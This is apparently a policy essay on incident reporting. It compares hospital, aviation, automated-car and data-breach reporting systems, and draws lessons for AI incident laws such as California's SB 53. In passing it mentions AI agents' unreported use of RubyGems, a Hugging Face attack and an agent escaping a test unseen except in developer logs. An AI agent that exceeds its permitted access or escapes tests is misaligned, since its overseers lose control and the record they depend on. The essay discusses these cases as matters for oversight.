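The calculation depends on what administrators told a federal inspector, and administrators had little reason to say that their staff feared them. Fear can also influence what people count as harm. A surgeon who dreads an inquiry may sincerely see an infection as an ordinary complication. Still, the later study found a similar pattern, in which staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and recording another 18 percent was not standard practice at the hospital.

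People report an event much more often when it is easy to recognise. In the 2012 sample, staff reported every patient fall, which hospitals train them to do, but only one of 17 problems involving catheters. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's reporting systems. These collisions are also easy to recognise, but nobody gets blamed for them, so the high reporting rate fits both the fear explanation and the recognition explanation.

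People also stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it. The Institute of Medicine lists feedback to reporters, clear definitions and training among the likely influences on reporting. It also describes an experiment in which people filed more reports while they were paid to do so and fewer once the payments stopped. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 captured events but changed a policy after only five, so staff could reasonably conclude that reporting was not worth the effort.

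### Comparing reports before and after a change

The ideal experiment would be to promise confidentiality to randomly chosen hospitals and compare them with the rest, but no one seems to have done this. The Institute of Medicine noted in 2000 that few if any of the states' reporting programmes had been rigorously evaluated. The available evidence is before-and-after counts, most of which have several possible explanations.

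In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, promised them confidentiality and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, said it received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the law introduced the duty, confidentiality and immunity together, and the new system probably also collected minor events that nobody had counted before. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of the extra reports came from confidentiality alone.

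Denmark extended the idea to medicine in 2004. Health workers must report errors to a national system, and a report can't lead to discipline by their employer, sanctions by the health authorities or prosecution. The system received about 6,000 reports in its first year and more than 100,000 a year by the early 2010s. But by then the duty had spread from hospitals to family doctors and municipal care, and patients had gained the right to report.

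Minnesota requires hospitals to report serious events on a state list, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Each year the state publishes the number and type of events at every hospital by name, but the hospitals' detailed analyses of causes stay confidential. The first annual report, in 2005, listed 99 events, and the 2024 report listed about 600. Hospitals kept reporting even though they were named, but nobody knows how many events they left out. The increase doesn't show that publicity encouraged reporting, because the state added events to the list over the years and hospitals may also have caused more harm.

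The number of reports may have grown in both places partly because the systems had been running longer. Colorado's mandatory programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, according to the Institute of Medicine. New systems tend to collect more reports as people learn about them, so a first-year count makes a poor baseline.

The two hospital studies also happen to provide a before-and-after test of the 2005 Act. The first patient safety organisations began work at about the end of 2008, just after the patients in the first sample had left hospital, and the second sample came ten years later. Hospitals captured more events in the second sample, but they found most of them through record reviews and monitoring, so the comparison is weak evidence that legal protection made staff more candid.

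### How NASA's aviation system works

The case for confidentiality looks strongest in American aviation. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

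The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting system in response. Pilots were reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the system to NASA, according to the Institute of Medicine. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with FAA money but no power to punish anyone. A report goes through these steps:

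1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes an event. The report can go straight to NASA or through an airline that forwards it.
2. A NASA analyst with aviation experience reads the report and may contact the reporter for details. NASA rejects anonymous reports.
3. The analyst removes everything that could identify the reporter. After that, nobody can trace the report back to its author.
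4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it. It doesn't need the FAA's permission, and one report is enough if the danger is serious.
5. NASA publishes a selection of the reports, without names, in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA will normally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule unintentionally if the pilot files a report within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and put the violation on record. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and a separate public body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

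The immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report, while confidentiality by itself only removes a reason to stay silent. For example, a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude might keep their licence by spending half an hour on a form.

### What the aviation numbers can't show

NASA was receiving just over 30,000 reports a year at the end of the 1990s and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

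Much of this growth could be due to easier reporting, so it is not a good measure of candour. NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, 107,100 of them through airlines, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to justify the system's paperwork. An employee fills in the airline's own form and the airline passes the data on electronically, which saves the employee from reporting twice.

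It also means most reporters have already told their employer. Some airlines run programmes in which a committee of company, employee and FAA representatives reviews reports that identify the flight and the pilot. The reporters are willing to be identified to their employer and the regulator, presumably because both have agreed to limit punishment. For them, that agreement may matter more than secrecy.

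The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of dangerous events. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports and that several people may describe the same event. It is unclear whether a rise or a fall in reports is good news. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a safety foundation for charter airlines, records a drop from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that flying became safer, but acknowledges that people may just have reported less.

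Reporting a problem doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed either. NASA credits its reporting system with contributing to important changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical parts of a flight. But by 1999 the system had produced 23 years of warnings about confusion between aircraft call signs, and the Institute of Medicine found that no agency had permanently solved the problem.

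### Why AI companies differ from pilots

The table compares these systems with California's AI law.

| System | Who reports | Is it mandatory? | What the public sees | Protection beyond secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Individuals | No | Selected reports without names | Waiver of some penalties |
| US patient safety organisations | Hospitals and other providers | No | National statistics | Privilege in court |
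| Denmark's health system | Mostly individual staff | Yes, for staff | Summaries and lessons | No punishment because of the report |
| Minnesota's hospital law | Hospitals | Yes | Events at each named hospital | Little |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Yes | Yearly summary without names | None |

Removing a company's name from a report may not hide much, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands. The company is especially easy to identify if the report describes a well-known product. SB 53's reporting system also lacks the independence that made pilots trust NASA. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes a statement that the FAA "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from using the aviation reporting system. Cal OES does not enforce SB 53 itself, but it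 can pass a developer's report to the Attorney General's office or other agencies.

A legal duty also changes the decision, because a developer that stays silent about a critical safety incident breaks the law, while a pilot can choose not to report. Such duties do seem to produce reports from companies. In the late 1990s, the US drug regulator received roughly 235,000 reports a year. Manufacturers, which had to report, sent 90 percent of them, and only about 10 percent came directly from doctors and others, most of whom had no such duty. Some doctors told the manufacturer instead, so the gap exaggerates the difference in willingness to report.

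But the hospitals that reported five of 15 events also had a duty to report. A company has to judge whether an event meets the definition, and it can do so in its own favour. OpenAI described its agents' use of RubyGems as harmless and filed no formal report, even though the AI Office would have kept it confidential. The company may have believed the use was harmless, or it may have preferred not to find out more, and a promise of secrecy would help only in the second case.

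Confidentiality might improve the quality of AI incident reports more than it increases their number. In *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary* (2000), Michael Cohen, the president of a medication-safety institute, argued that voluntary systems provide better information for reducing errors. Cohen was not neutral, since his institute had founded a voluntary system, but people who run reporting systems also told the Institute of Medicine that they would rather have good information on a few cases than poor information on many. They valued the narrative most, but SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement". A developer that trusted Cal OES could volunteer the cause and the warning signs it had missed, though it is unknown whether any would.

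### Reports from AI companies' employees

The closest AI equivalent of a pilot is an employee who notices a model misbehaving, and a company can't report what its employees don't pass on. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders did not see the importance of what one of the company's teams had noticed in May. Nothing suggests that the team kept quiet out of fear. The failure looks more like the ones in hospitals, where staff often had the facts but did not recognise their importance or convey it to others.

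Some employees will be afraid to report, though, and copying NASA's aviation system would not reassure them. People who report to that system can avoid having their licences suspended, but AI engineers don't need a government licence. They are more likely to worry about losing their jobs or breaking a confidentiality agreement. All three states have whistleblower rules, but those are designed for accusations, and an engineer may only want to describe a close call.

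NASA's reporting system for railway workers is a more useful model for AI than its aviation system. Each participating railway company signs an agreement with the federal regulator, and NASA says reporters are entitled to protection from action by their employer as well as from fines. An AI version would need developers to accept similar terms, and it would start small. The railway system is expected to receive about 4,000 reports a year, compared with 126,000 in aviation.

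Neither a confidential channel nor a legal duty to report would show how many incidents go unreported. Hospitals' reporting rates are known only because inspectors read a sample of patients' records and checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded the events they found. A regulator could likewise check a sample of a developer's logs against its incident reports, if it had the right to see the logs.

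## What happens when a regulator keeps an alarming finding to itself?

A regulator can have the right information and still act too slowly, and outsiders can't object if they haven't seen that information. In December 2018 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimated that a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed it. The FAA did not publish the estimate. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the next crash came 97 days after the estimate.

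The FAA produced the estimate itself rather than receiving it in a company's confidential report. The case is still relevant to AI incident laws, because they also give regulators warnings that few other people can see.

### The first crash and the public warning

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a 737 MAX, whose engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

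On Flight 610 the sensor was faulty, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes Boeing and the FAA but quotes their documents at length.

Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's approval. On 7 November the FAA issued a binding emergency directive that listed the signs of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the standard procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", in which the part of the tail that controls the nose's angle moves on its own. The FAA had deleted the only mention of MCAS from the draft. It later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency,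 in written answers printed in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing record, *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS to airlines, many of which had been asking for details. Newspapers reported on MCAS within 48 hours. From mid-November, anyone could learn that MCAS existed and was suspected of contributing to the crash, but not how dangerous the FAA thought it was.

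### How the FAA calculated the risk

To estimate how many accidents a known fault will cause, the FAA uses a method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. It completed the assessment of the MAX on 3 December 2018. The calculation combined these estimates:

1. The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and have a life of 30 years.
2. Sensors would fail at a certain rate, and some failures would make MCAS activate when it shouldn't.
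3. One crew in 100 would fail to recover from such an activation, even after the November directive.
4. A crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

The result was slightly more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths, or about 190 deaths per crash. If one crew in 100 fails to recover, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 unwanted activations over the life of the fleet.

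The committee described this as one fatal crash every two years. That average is correct over 30 years, but it exaggerates the danger the FAA was predicting for 2019, because only 387 of the expected 4,800 aircraft were in service that March.

As a rough calculation, if each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the fleet will accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes means one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, a fleet of 387 would have one crash in about 25 years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. In its own version of the assessment, Boeing estimated that the fleet would have 560 aircraft before the fix. Even if all 560 flew for all eight months from December to July, the chance of another crash would be about 4 percent. It would be about 8 percent if the 4,800 aircraft joined the fleet gradually and flew for an average of only 15 of the 30 years.

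This makes the FAA's decision easier to understand. Its review form describes the risk to the fleet as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines installed the new software. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator in August 2019, told CNBC that the assessment was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Still, a 4 percent chance of losing an airliner full of people is high by aviation standards. On 15 November, Boeing's own safety board had classified the fault as a safety issue because it judged the chance of disaster to be greater than one in a billion flights.

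The 4 percent also depends heavily on how well pilots respond. If one crew in ten failed to recover instead of one in 100, the forecast would rise from 15 crashes to 150, and the chance of a crash before the fix to about one in three.

The FAA's analysis was probably far too optimistic, although Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said after the second crash that it had been correct. By the same rough calculation, the FAA's figures implied only about a 1 percent chance of another crash in the 97 days after the assessment. They also implied about one unwanted activation in that time, and at least one occurred, on the flight that crashed. One event is weak evidence, but it suggests that the FAA misjudged how pilots would respond rather than how often sensors would fail.

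### Who had seen the estimate

FAA engineers presented the analysis to a review board in the agency's Seattle office. The FAA's written answers give three dates for this: 28 November, 12 December and 6 February. The first is before the assessment was finished, so the board presumably saw a draft.

It is unclear who else received the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. DeFazio asked for a list of everyone in the safety branch and the administrator's office who had received the analysis before the second crash. The FAA replied that the staff who prepared the analysis had already given interviews, but it did not say who had received it.

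Bahrami had briefed DeFazio and another senior legislator about Lion Air on 14 February 2019. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA called the crash a "one-off" and focused on the pilots' mistakes. The legislators who oversaw the FAA apparently did not hear about the estimate, and Bahrami could not have told them the details if he didn't know them himself.

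Boeing was better informed. DeFazio said the analysis had stayed within the FAA and Boeing, and Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own assessment was consistent with the FAA's conclusions.

Parts of the assessment reached *The Wall Street Journal* in July 2019, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The committee published the whole document on 11 December 2019. The FAA had marked it as subject to export controls, so the committee first had to agree that withholding it was against the national interest.

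| Date | What happened | Was it public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes | Yes |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues its emergency directive | Yes, without any mention of MCAS |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines | Yes, within 48 hours |
| 3 December 2018 | The FAA completes its estimate of about 15 crashes | No |
| 14 February 2019 | The FAA briefs two senior legislators | No |
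| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | Yes |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX | Yes |
| July 2019 | A newspaper reports parts of the estimate | In part |
| 11 December 2019 | The committee publishes the estimate | Yes |

### Were the FAA's reasons good enough?

The FAA argues it acted at once. It issued the directive nine days after the crash and had decided by then that Boeing must redesign MCAS. It says it would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting immediately, and that the assessment was only one of the tools it used. Boeing also says the timetable followed the FAA's established process.

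The directive was a real but weak step. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who testified at the December hearing, criticised it for not explaining how MCAS worked and not requiring any training. It gave pilots a long list of possible symptoms that did not point clearly to MCAS. Endsley added that an MCAS malfunction looked and felt significantly different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so the directive's procedure could slow their diagnosis.

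At the hearing, Dickson also said that the FAA "really didn't know what the root cause" was when it did the assessment, and investigators needed a year to finish their report on Lion Air. But in written answers after the hearing, the FAA said it had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. That was enough for the FAA to demand a redesign. Uncertainty about the other causes, such as maintenance, was a poor reason to be confident that the aircraft was safe in the meantime.

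The main reason was trust in pilots. Bahrami told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system", and Dickson, a former airline pilot, said that every pilot learns to handle a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had evidence that this training might not be enough. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react within four seconds. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of giving the FAA this result, so the FAA may have made its estimate without it.

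Airlines all over the world flew the MAX, so the FAA needed an estimate that was realistic for all of their crews. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, thought the bigger problem was that some foreign airlines trained their pilots poorly. Even if he was right, this is not a good defence of the assessment.

Finally, the FAA argued that it waits for data. On 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian crash, it announced that its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave it no basis for grounding the MAX, and that no foreign regulator had provided data to justify it. China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had already grounded the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after Boeing showed it that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position that would have allowed MCAS to activate. Fox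 Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* quotes the FAA as saying that it had completed another risk assessment on 12 March. The agency told FlightGlobal that this assessment supported the grounding.

The FAA's public statement of 12 March was misleading because it asked other regulators for evidence without mentioning the agency's own assessment, which forecast 15 crashes. In testimony to Congress that May, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2019), the agency described its response to both crashes as guided by facts and data. In written testimony for the December hearing, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, Dickson (2019) called transparency one of the keys to restoring public trust but did not mention the assessment.

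Outside experts eventually examined the FAA's method because Congress required it by law, and the National Academies published the study, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology*, in 2022. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the problem is that the method uses subjective judgments in place of data and turns them into very precise probabilities. One example is the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would recover.

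### What others could have done with the estimate

Nobody knows what would have happened if the FAA had published its estimate in December 2018, but several groups would have had both a reason and the means to act.

If the FAA had published its finding, pilots could have used it to demand better training. On 27 November, the American Airlines pilots' union met Boeing officials and complained angrily that nobody had told pilots about MCAS. A week later, the union could have pointed out that the FAA itself expected one crew in 100 to lose the aircraft. Boeing was arguing for as little training as possible. On 30 January, it told the FAA that MCAS did not affect flight safety and that pilots moving from the previous 737 needed only written material about it. The FAA official in charge of training standards agreed on 1 March to evaluate this proposal but doubted it would meet the requirements.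 The second aircraft crashed on 10 March.

Airlines could have tested the assumption about pilots. If their simulators could reproduce the fault, they could have exposed crews to it without warning and counted how many recovered. A few dozen crews would have been enough to show whether the true failure rate was closer to one in 100 or one in ten. Airlines could also have delayed taking new aircraft, of which Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the two crashes.

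Foreign regulators could have grounded the MAX or required simulator training without the FAA's permission. Many acted within two days of the Ethiopian crash, when they had far less information than the FAA. At least one would plausibly have acted earlier if it had seen an official forecast of 15 crashes. DeFazio, who called the analysis chilling when it became public, could have held a hearing before the second crash instead of after it.

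Publication also might not have prevented the crash. Airlines and regulators had known about MCAS since November and kept the aircraft flying. Many were used to following the FAA's lead and might have accepted its view that the short-term risk was low. The 97 days might also have been too short for new training to reach every crew. Publication would probably have led to more training somewhere, but it is much less certain that it would have stopped Flight 302 from taking off.

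Engineers at the agency who expect their estimates to be published and make headlines may also write vaguer ones, just as companies that fear lawsuits write vaguer incident reports. Journalists would probably have reported "15 crashes" without explaining that this was a forecast for 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The FAA could have reduced this problem by publishing the assumptions and the short-term risk along with the total. A rule requiring it to publish estimates above a certain level of risk would have removed its discretion over whether to publish.

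### How an AI regulator would compare

The MAX is one case, and people study it because it ended badly. Regulators presumably have many worrying analyses that weren't followed by a disaster, so the case can't show how often secrecy leads to harm. It also doesn't show that secrecy caused the FAA's decision, since the agency might have made the same choice in public. But secrecy did prevent anyone from challenging the assumption about pilots before the second crash.

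An AI regulator would depend on the company it oversees, as the FAA does. According to the FAA's written answers in the hearing record, manufacturers and other outside parties do about 94 percent of the analysis and testing needed to certify aircraft. The FAA office that oversaw this work at Boeing had about 45 employees, while Boeing's unit had 1,500. The FAA replies that much of the delegated work is routine and that its staff oversee Boeing's system, not each of the 1,500 people. But the FAA still relied on Boeing to report bad news such as the simulator result. Cal OES is in a weaker position because SB 53 entitles it only to a short statement about an incident, and the developer has the logs.

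The economic stakes are also similar. The MAX was Boeing's best-selling jet, and grounding it would have hurt the company and its customers. Bahrami had worked for a trade group representing Boeing from 2013 to 2017, though he had no part in certifying the MAX. DeFazio asked the FAA whether Bahrami and Boeing had discussed the cost of a grounding before the second crash. The FAA referred him to an interview in which Bahrami recalled no conversations with Boeing about the MAX in that period. This doesn't prove that money influenced the decision. An agency overseeing a few very valuable AI companies would face the same suspicion, which would be harder to answer if the agency kept its reasoning secret.

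In other ways the FAA had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It could ground an aircraft immediately, while Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to stop a company from using a model. The FAA also had decades of data on how often parts fail, an established way to forecast crashes from them, and a known number of nearly identical aircraft. An AI regulator might have only a worrying description of what a model did. Officials could dismiss that more easily than a forecast of 15 crashes, and outsiders would have no calculation to check.

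Aviation accidents are also hard to hide. Foreign regulators acted without seeing the FAA's analysis because the same new aircraft model had crashed twice within five months. If an AI model caused two similar incidents in different countries, investigators might not realise for months, as with RubyGems, that the same model was involved.

An AI regulator could find it easier to act quickly than an aviation regulator, because a developer can often switch off a model or restrict access to it within hours, at least if nobody else has a copy. Boeing told American Airlines' pilots in November 2018 that new software for the MAX might take about six weeks, but the plane was still grounded when the committee published its report in September 2020.

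An AI regulator might have to omit some technical details from a public warning because attackers could use them, a problem the FAA's estimate did not pose. The regulator could still say how serious it thinks the danger is and what it assumes about the safeguards.

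## What does publishing incident reports achieve, and what does it cost?

Publishing incident reports helps outsiders discover problems and challenge a company's account of them, and sometimes helps people protect themselves. There is less evidence that it makes companies safer. Most of what we know comes from two American policies. One requires reports of crashes involving automated cars, and the government largely publishes those reports. The other requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data.

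### What the public can read about automated-car crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in vehicles such as robotaxis. It also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road.

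A company must report a crash within five days if one of these systems was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had serious consequences. These include a death, someone being taken to hospital, an airbag going off, and a vehicle hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes that only damage property, and most of these reports are due monthly.

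Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the five days start when the company hears an allegation from any source, even a newspaper, and it must report on time even if it hasn't yet verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

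NHTSA posts the reports online every month. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, readers can see the company, the model, the month and what the vehicle hit. The agency removes personal details, and companies can ask it to withhold three other items: the version of the automation system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA refuses to keep anything else confidential because police and public crash databases already release similar information.

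Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the Trump administration kept the order's structure but eased some of the duties from June 2025. Some people had expected it to repeal the order. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for the worst crashes and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. It also excluded many minor collisions in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi. The agency expects companies to spend about 19,000 hours a year on reports, down from 31,000. But the change makes trends harder to interpret, since a drop in reported robotaxi crashes after June 2025 could simply reflect the narrower rules.

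### What outsiders have found in the data

Journalists have used the published reports to find fatal crashes that nobody had publicly connected to automation. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four of these fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more in November. Local people may have known about each crash without knowing that the software was on. An anonymised yearly summary like California's would not have told them. The reports don't establish that the software caused these crashes, but they give families and reporters a reason to ask whether it did.

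In 2024, the researchers Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding used the data to compare automated cars' crashes with similar crashes by human drivers, and found that the automated cars did worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, combines its published crash reports with its own mileage figures to argue that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

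NHTSA says the reports have informed many investigations. This is a benefit of reporting rather than publication, because the agency would have had the same reports if it had kept them secret.

### Counts that punish careful companies

NHTSA does not collect the number of miles each company's vehicles drive, so readers can't calculate a crash rate. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a better record than one with ten crashes in a million miles, but it looks ten times worse in the published data.

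The companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. Some receive crash data automatically from their cars. Others may hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

This makes Tesla's total hard to interpret. NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports a year from 43 companies, or roughly 310 a month, so Tesla's 236 crashes in July would be about three-quarters of a typical month's total. Tesla's systems may be more dangerous than its competitors', its customers may use them more, its connected cars may detect more crashes, or all three may be true.

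Several organisations asked NHTSA to collect mileage. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is an early-warning system, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, but the public can't ask follow-up questions and may not see the answers. In March 2026, for example, Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) to withhold material the company had supplied about eight reported incidents.

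The same problem would affect AI developers. A company that monitors all its agents will find more misbehaviour than one that monitors a tenth of them, and a league table would rank it worse because it monitored more. The best remedy is to also publish figures such as how many hours the agents ran and what share of their activity the company monitored. Without those figures, a regulator should probably not publish totals by company, though it could still publish descriptions of individual incidents.

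### Trade secrets

For about a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to withhold the narrative of every crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. *The Washington Post* had already sued NHTSA to obtain withheld data about Tesla's driver-assistance crashes. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its systems, The Drive reported.

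The judge mostly agreed with Tesla. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that version data and narratives could stay secret because releasing them would harm Tesla's competitive position. But NHTSA had not shown that revealing whether the cars were in suitable conditions would cause harm. In an earlier dispute, an appeals court ruled that NHTSA could not withhold key data on major accidents, according to Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008).

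In May 2026, a few weeks after winning the right to keep them confidential, Tesla released all 17 of its robotaxi crash narratives anyway. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes, so secrecy had probably made Tesla look worse than it deserved. The narratives also revealed that a human was driving the car remotely in at least two crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

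Competitive harm is still a serious objection to publishing, because an honest account of an AI incident might reveal to rivals what an unreleased model can do. But Tesla's competitors published their narratives and stayed in business. NHTSA lists the few items a company may ask to withhold and requires it to justify each request, which protects real secrets without hiding the whole event.

### What Cruise left out

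On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The next day, its staff met federal and state officials and tried to play them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that poor internet had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted filing a false report.

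Publication would not have corrected this account, because the public would have read the same incomplete version. It may even have made Cruise less candid, since the law firm found that the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. But the meetings with officials were private, and Cruise still wasn't candid. California found out because officials compared what they knew and there was a video to check.

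Such comparisons become harder when a company claims confidentiality. NHTSA says federal law prevents it from giving redacted information even to state governments.

### Whether publication reduces reporting

NHTSA expects more than 9,000 crash reports a year, so companies do report events that they know will become public, though some report late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it was auditing the company because numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. The published files include the month of each crash and the date of each report, so outsiders can also look for delays.

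But car crashes are a favourable case for publication because they are hard to hide. A crash leaves a damaged vehicle and often witnesses, an injured person and a police file. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies haven't reported. An AI agent that escapes from a test may leave no evidence except the developer's own logs, so a company that fears publicity can hide the escape more easily. Unless the regulator can inspect those logs, the fear that publication will reduce reporting deserves more weight for AI than for cars.

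### Do data-breach notices reduce identity theft?

California's law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen took effect in 2003, and 44 other states had similar laws by the end of 2009. These laws could reduce identity theft because people who receive a notice can cancel a card or freeze their credit, and because companies may protect data better to avoid having to send notices.

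*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that hadn't. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, population and complaints about other fraud.

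It is uncertain how much breach notification laws reduce identity theft. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* describes a 2008 version of the study by Romanosky and colleagues, with data up to 2007, that found a reduction of about 2 percent. A later draft estimated 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. When the researchers measured identity thefts per person, the estimate fell to about 4 percent and was only marginally significant. Stricter laws did not work better than weaker ones.

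The complaints also cover every kind of identity theft, including stolen wallets. Data breaches at companies caused at most about 35 percent of the thefts with a known cause. If the 6.1 percent fall in total complaints came entirely from fewer thefts through breaches, those thefts must have fallen by about 17 percent or more. That would be a large drop for notices to cause, since many people ignore them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

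Later studies disagree about whether the laws work:

- Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state with a weighted mix of states that had not yet adopted the same rule. Identity-theft complaints fell by 5.6 percent after a basic notification law and by 9.6 percent after a requirement to notify a state regulator. They rose by 4.9 percent in states that made companies disclose even breaches they judged low-risk.
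- Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches and no longer-term fall in misuse of the data.
- Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punish a company after a breach. Thieves had stolen 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot in 2014. After the news came out, shops with a competitor within three miles did no worse than shops without one.

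None of these results is conclusive. Breach counts are unreliable because the laws make companies disclose breaches they would once have hidden, which could mask a real fall in breaches. The Home Depot estimate for sales is close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a 10 percent drop. The estimate for customer visits is also close to zero and is more precise. Kesari could not determine why notifying regulators seemed to help, but suggests that regulators have more expertise and resources than consumers.

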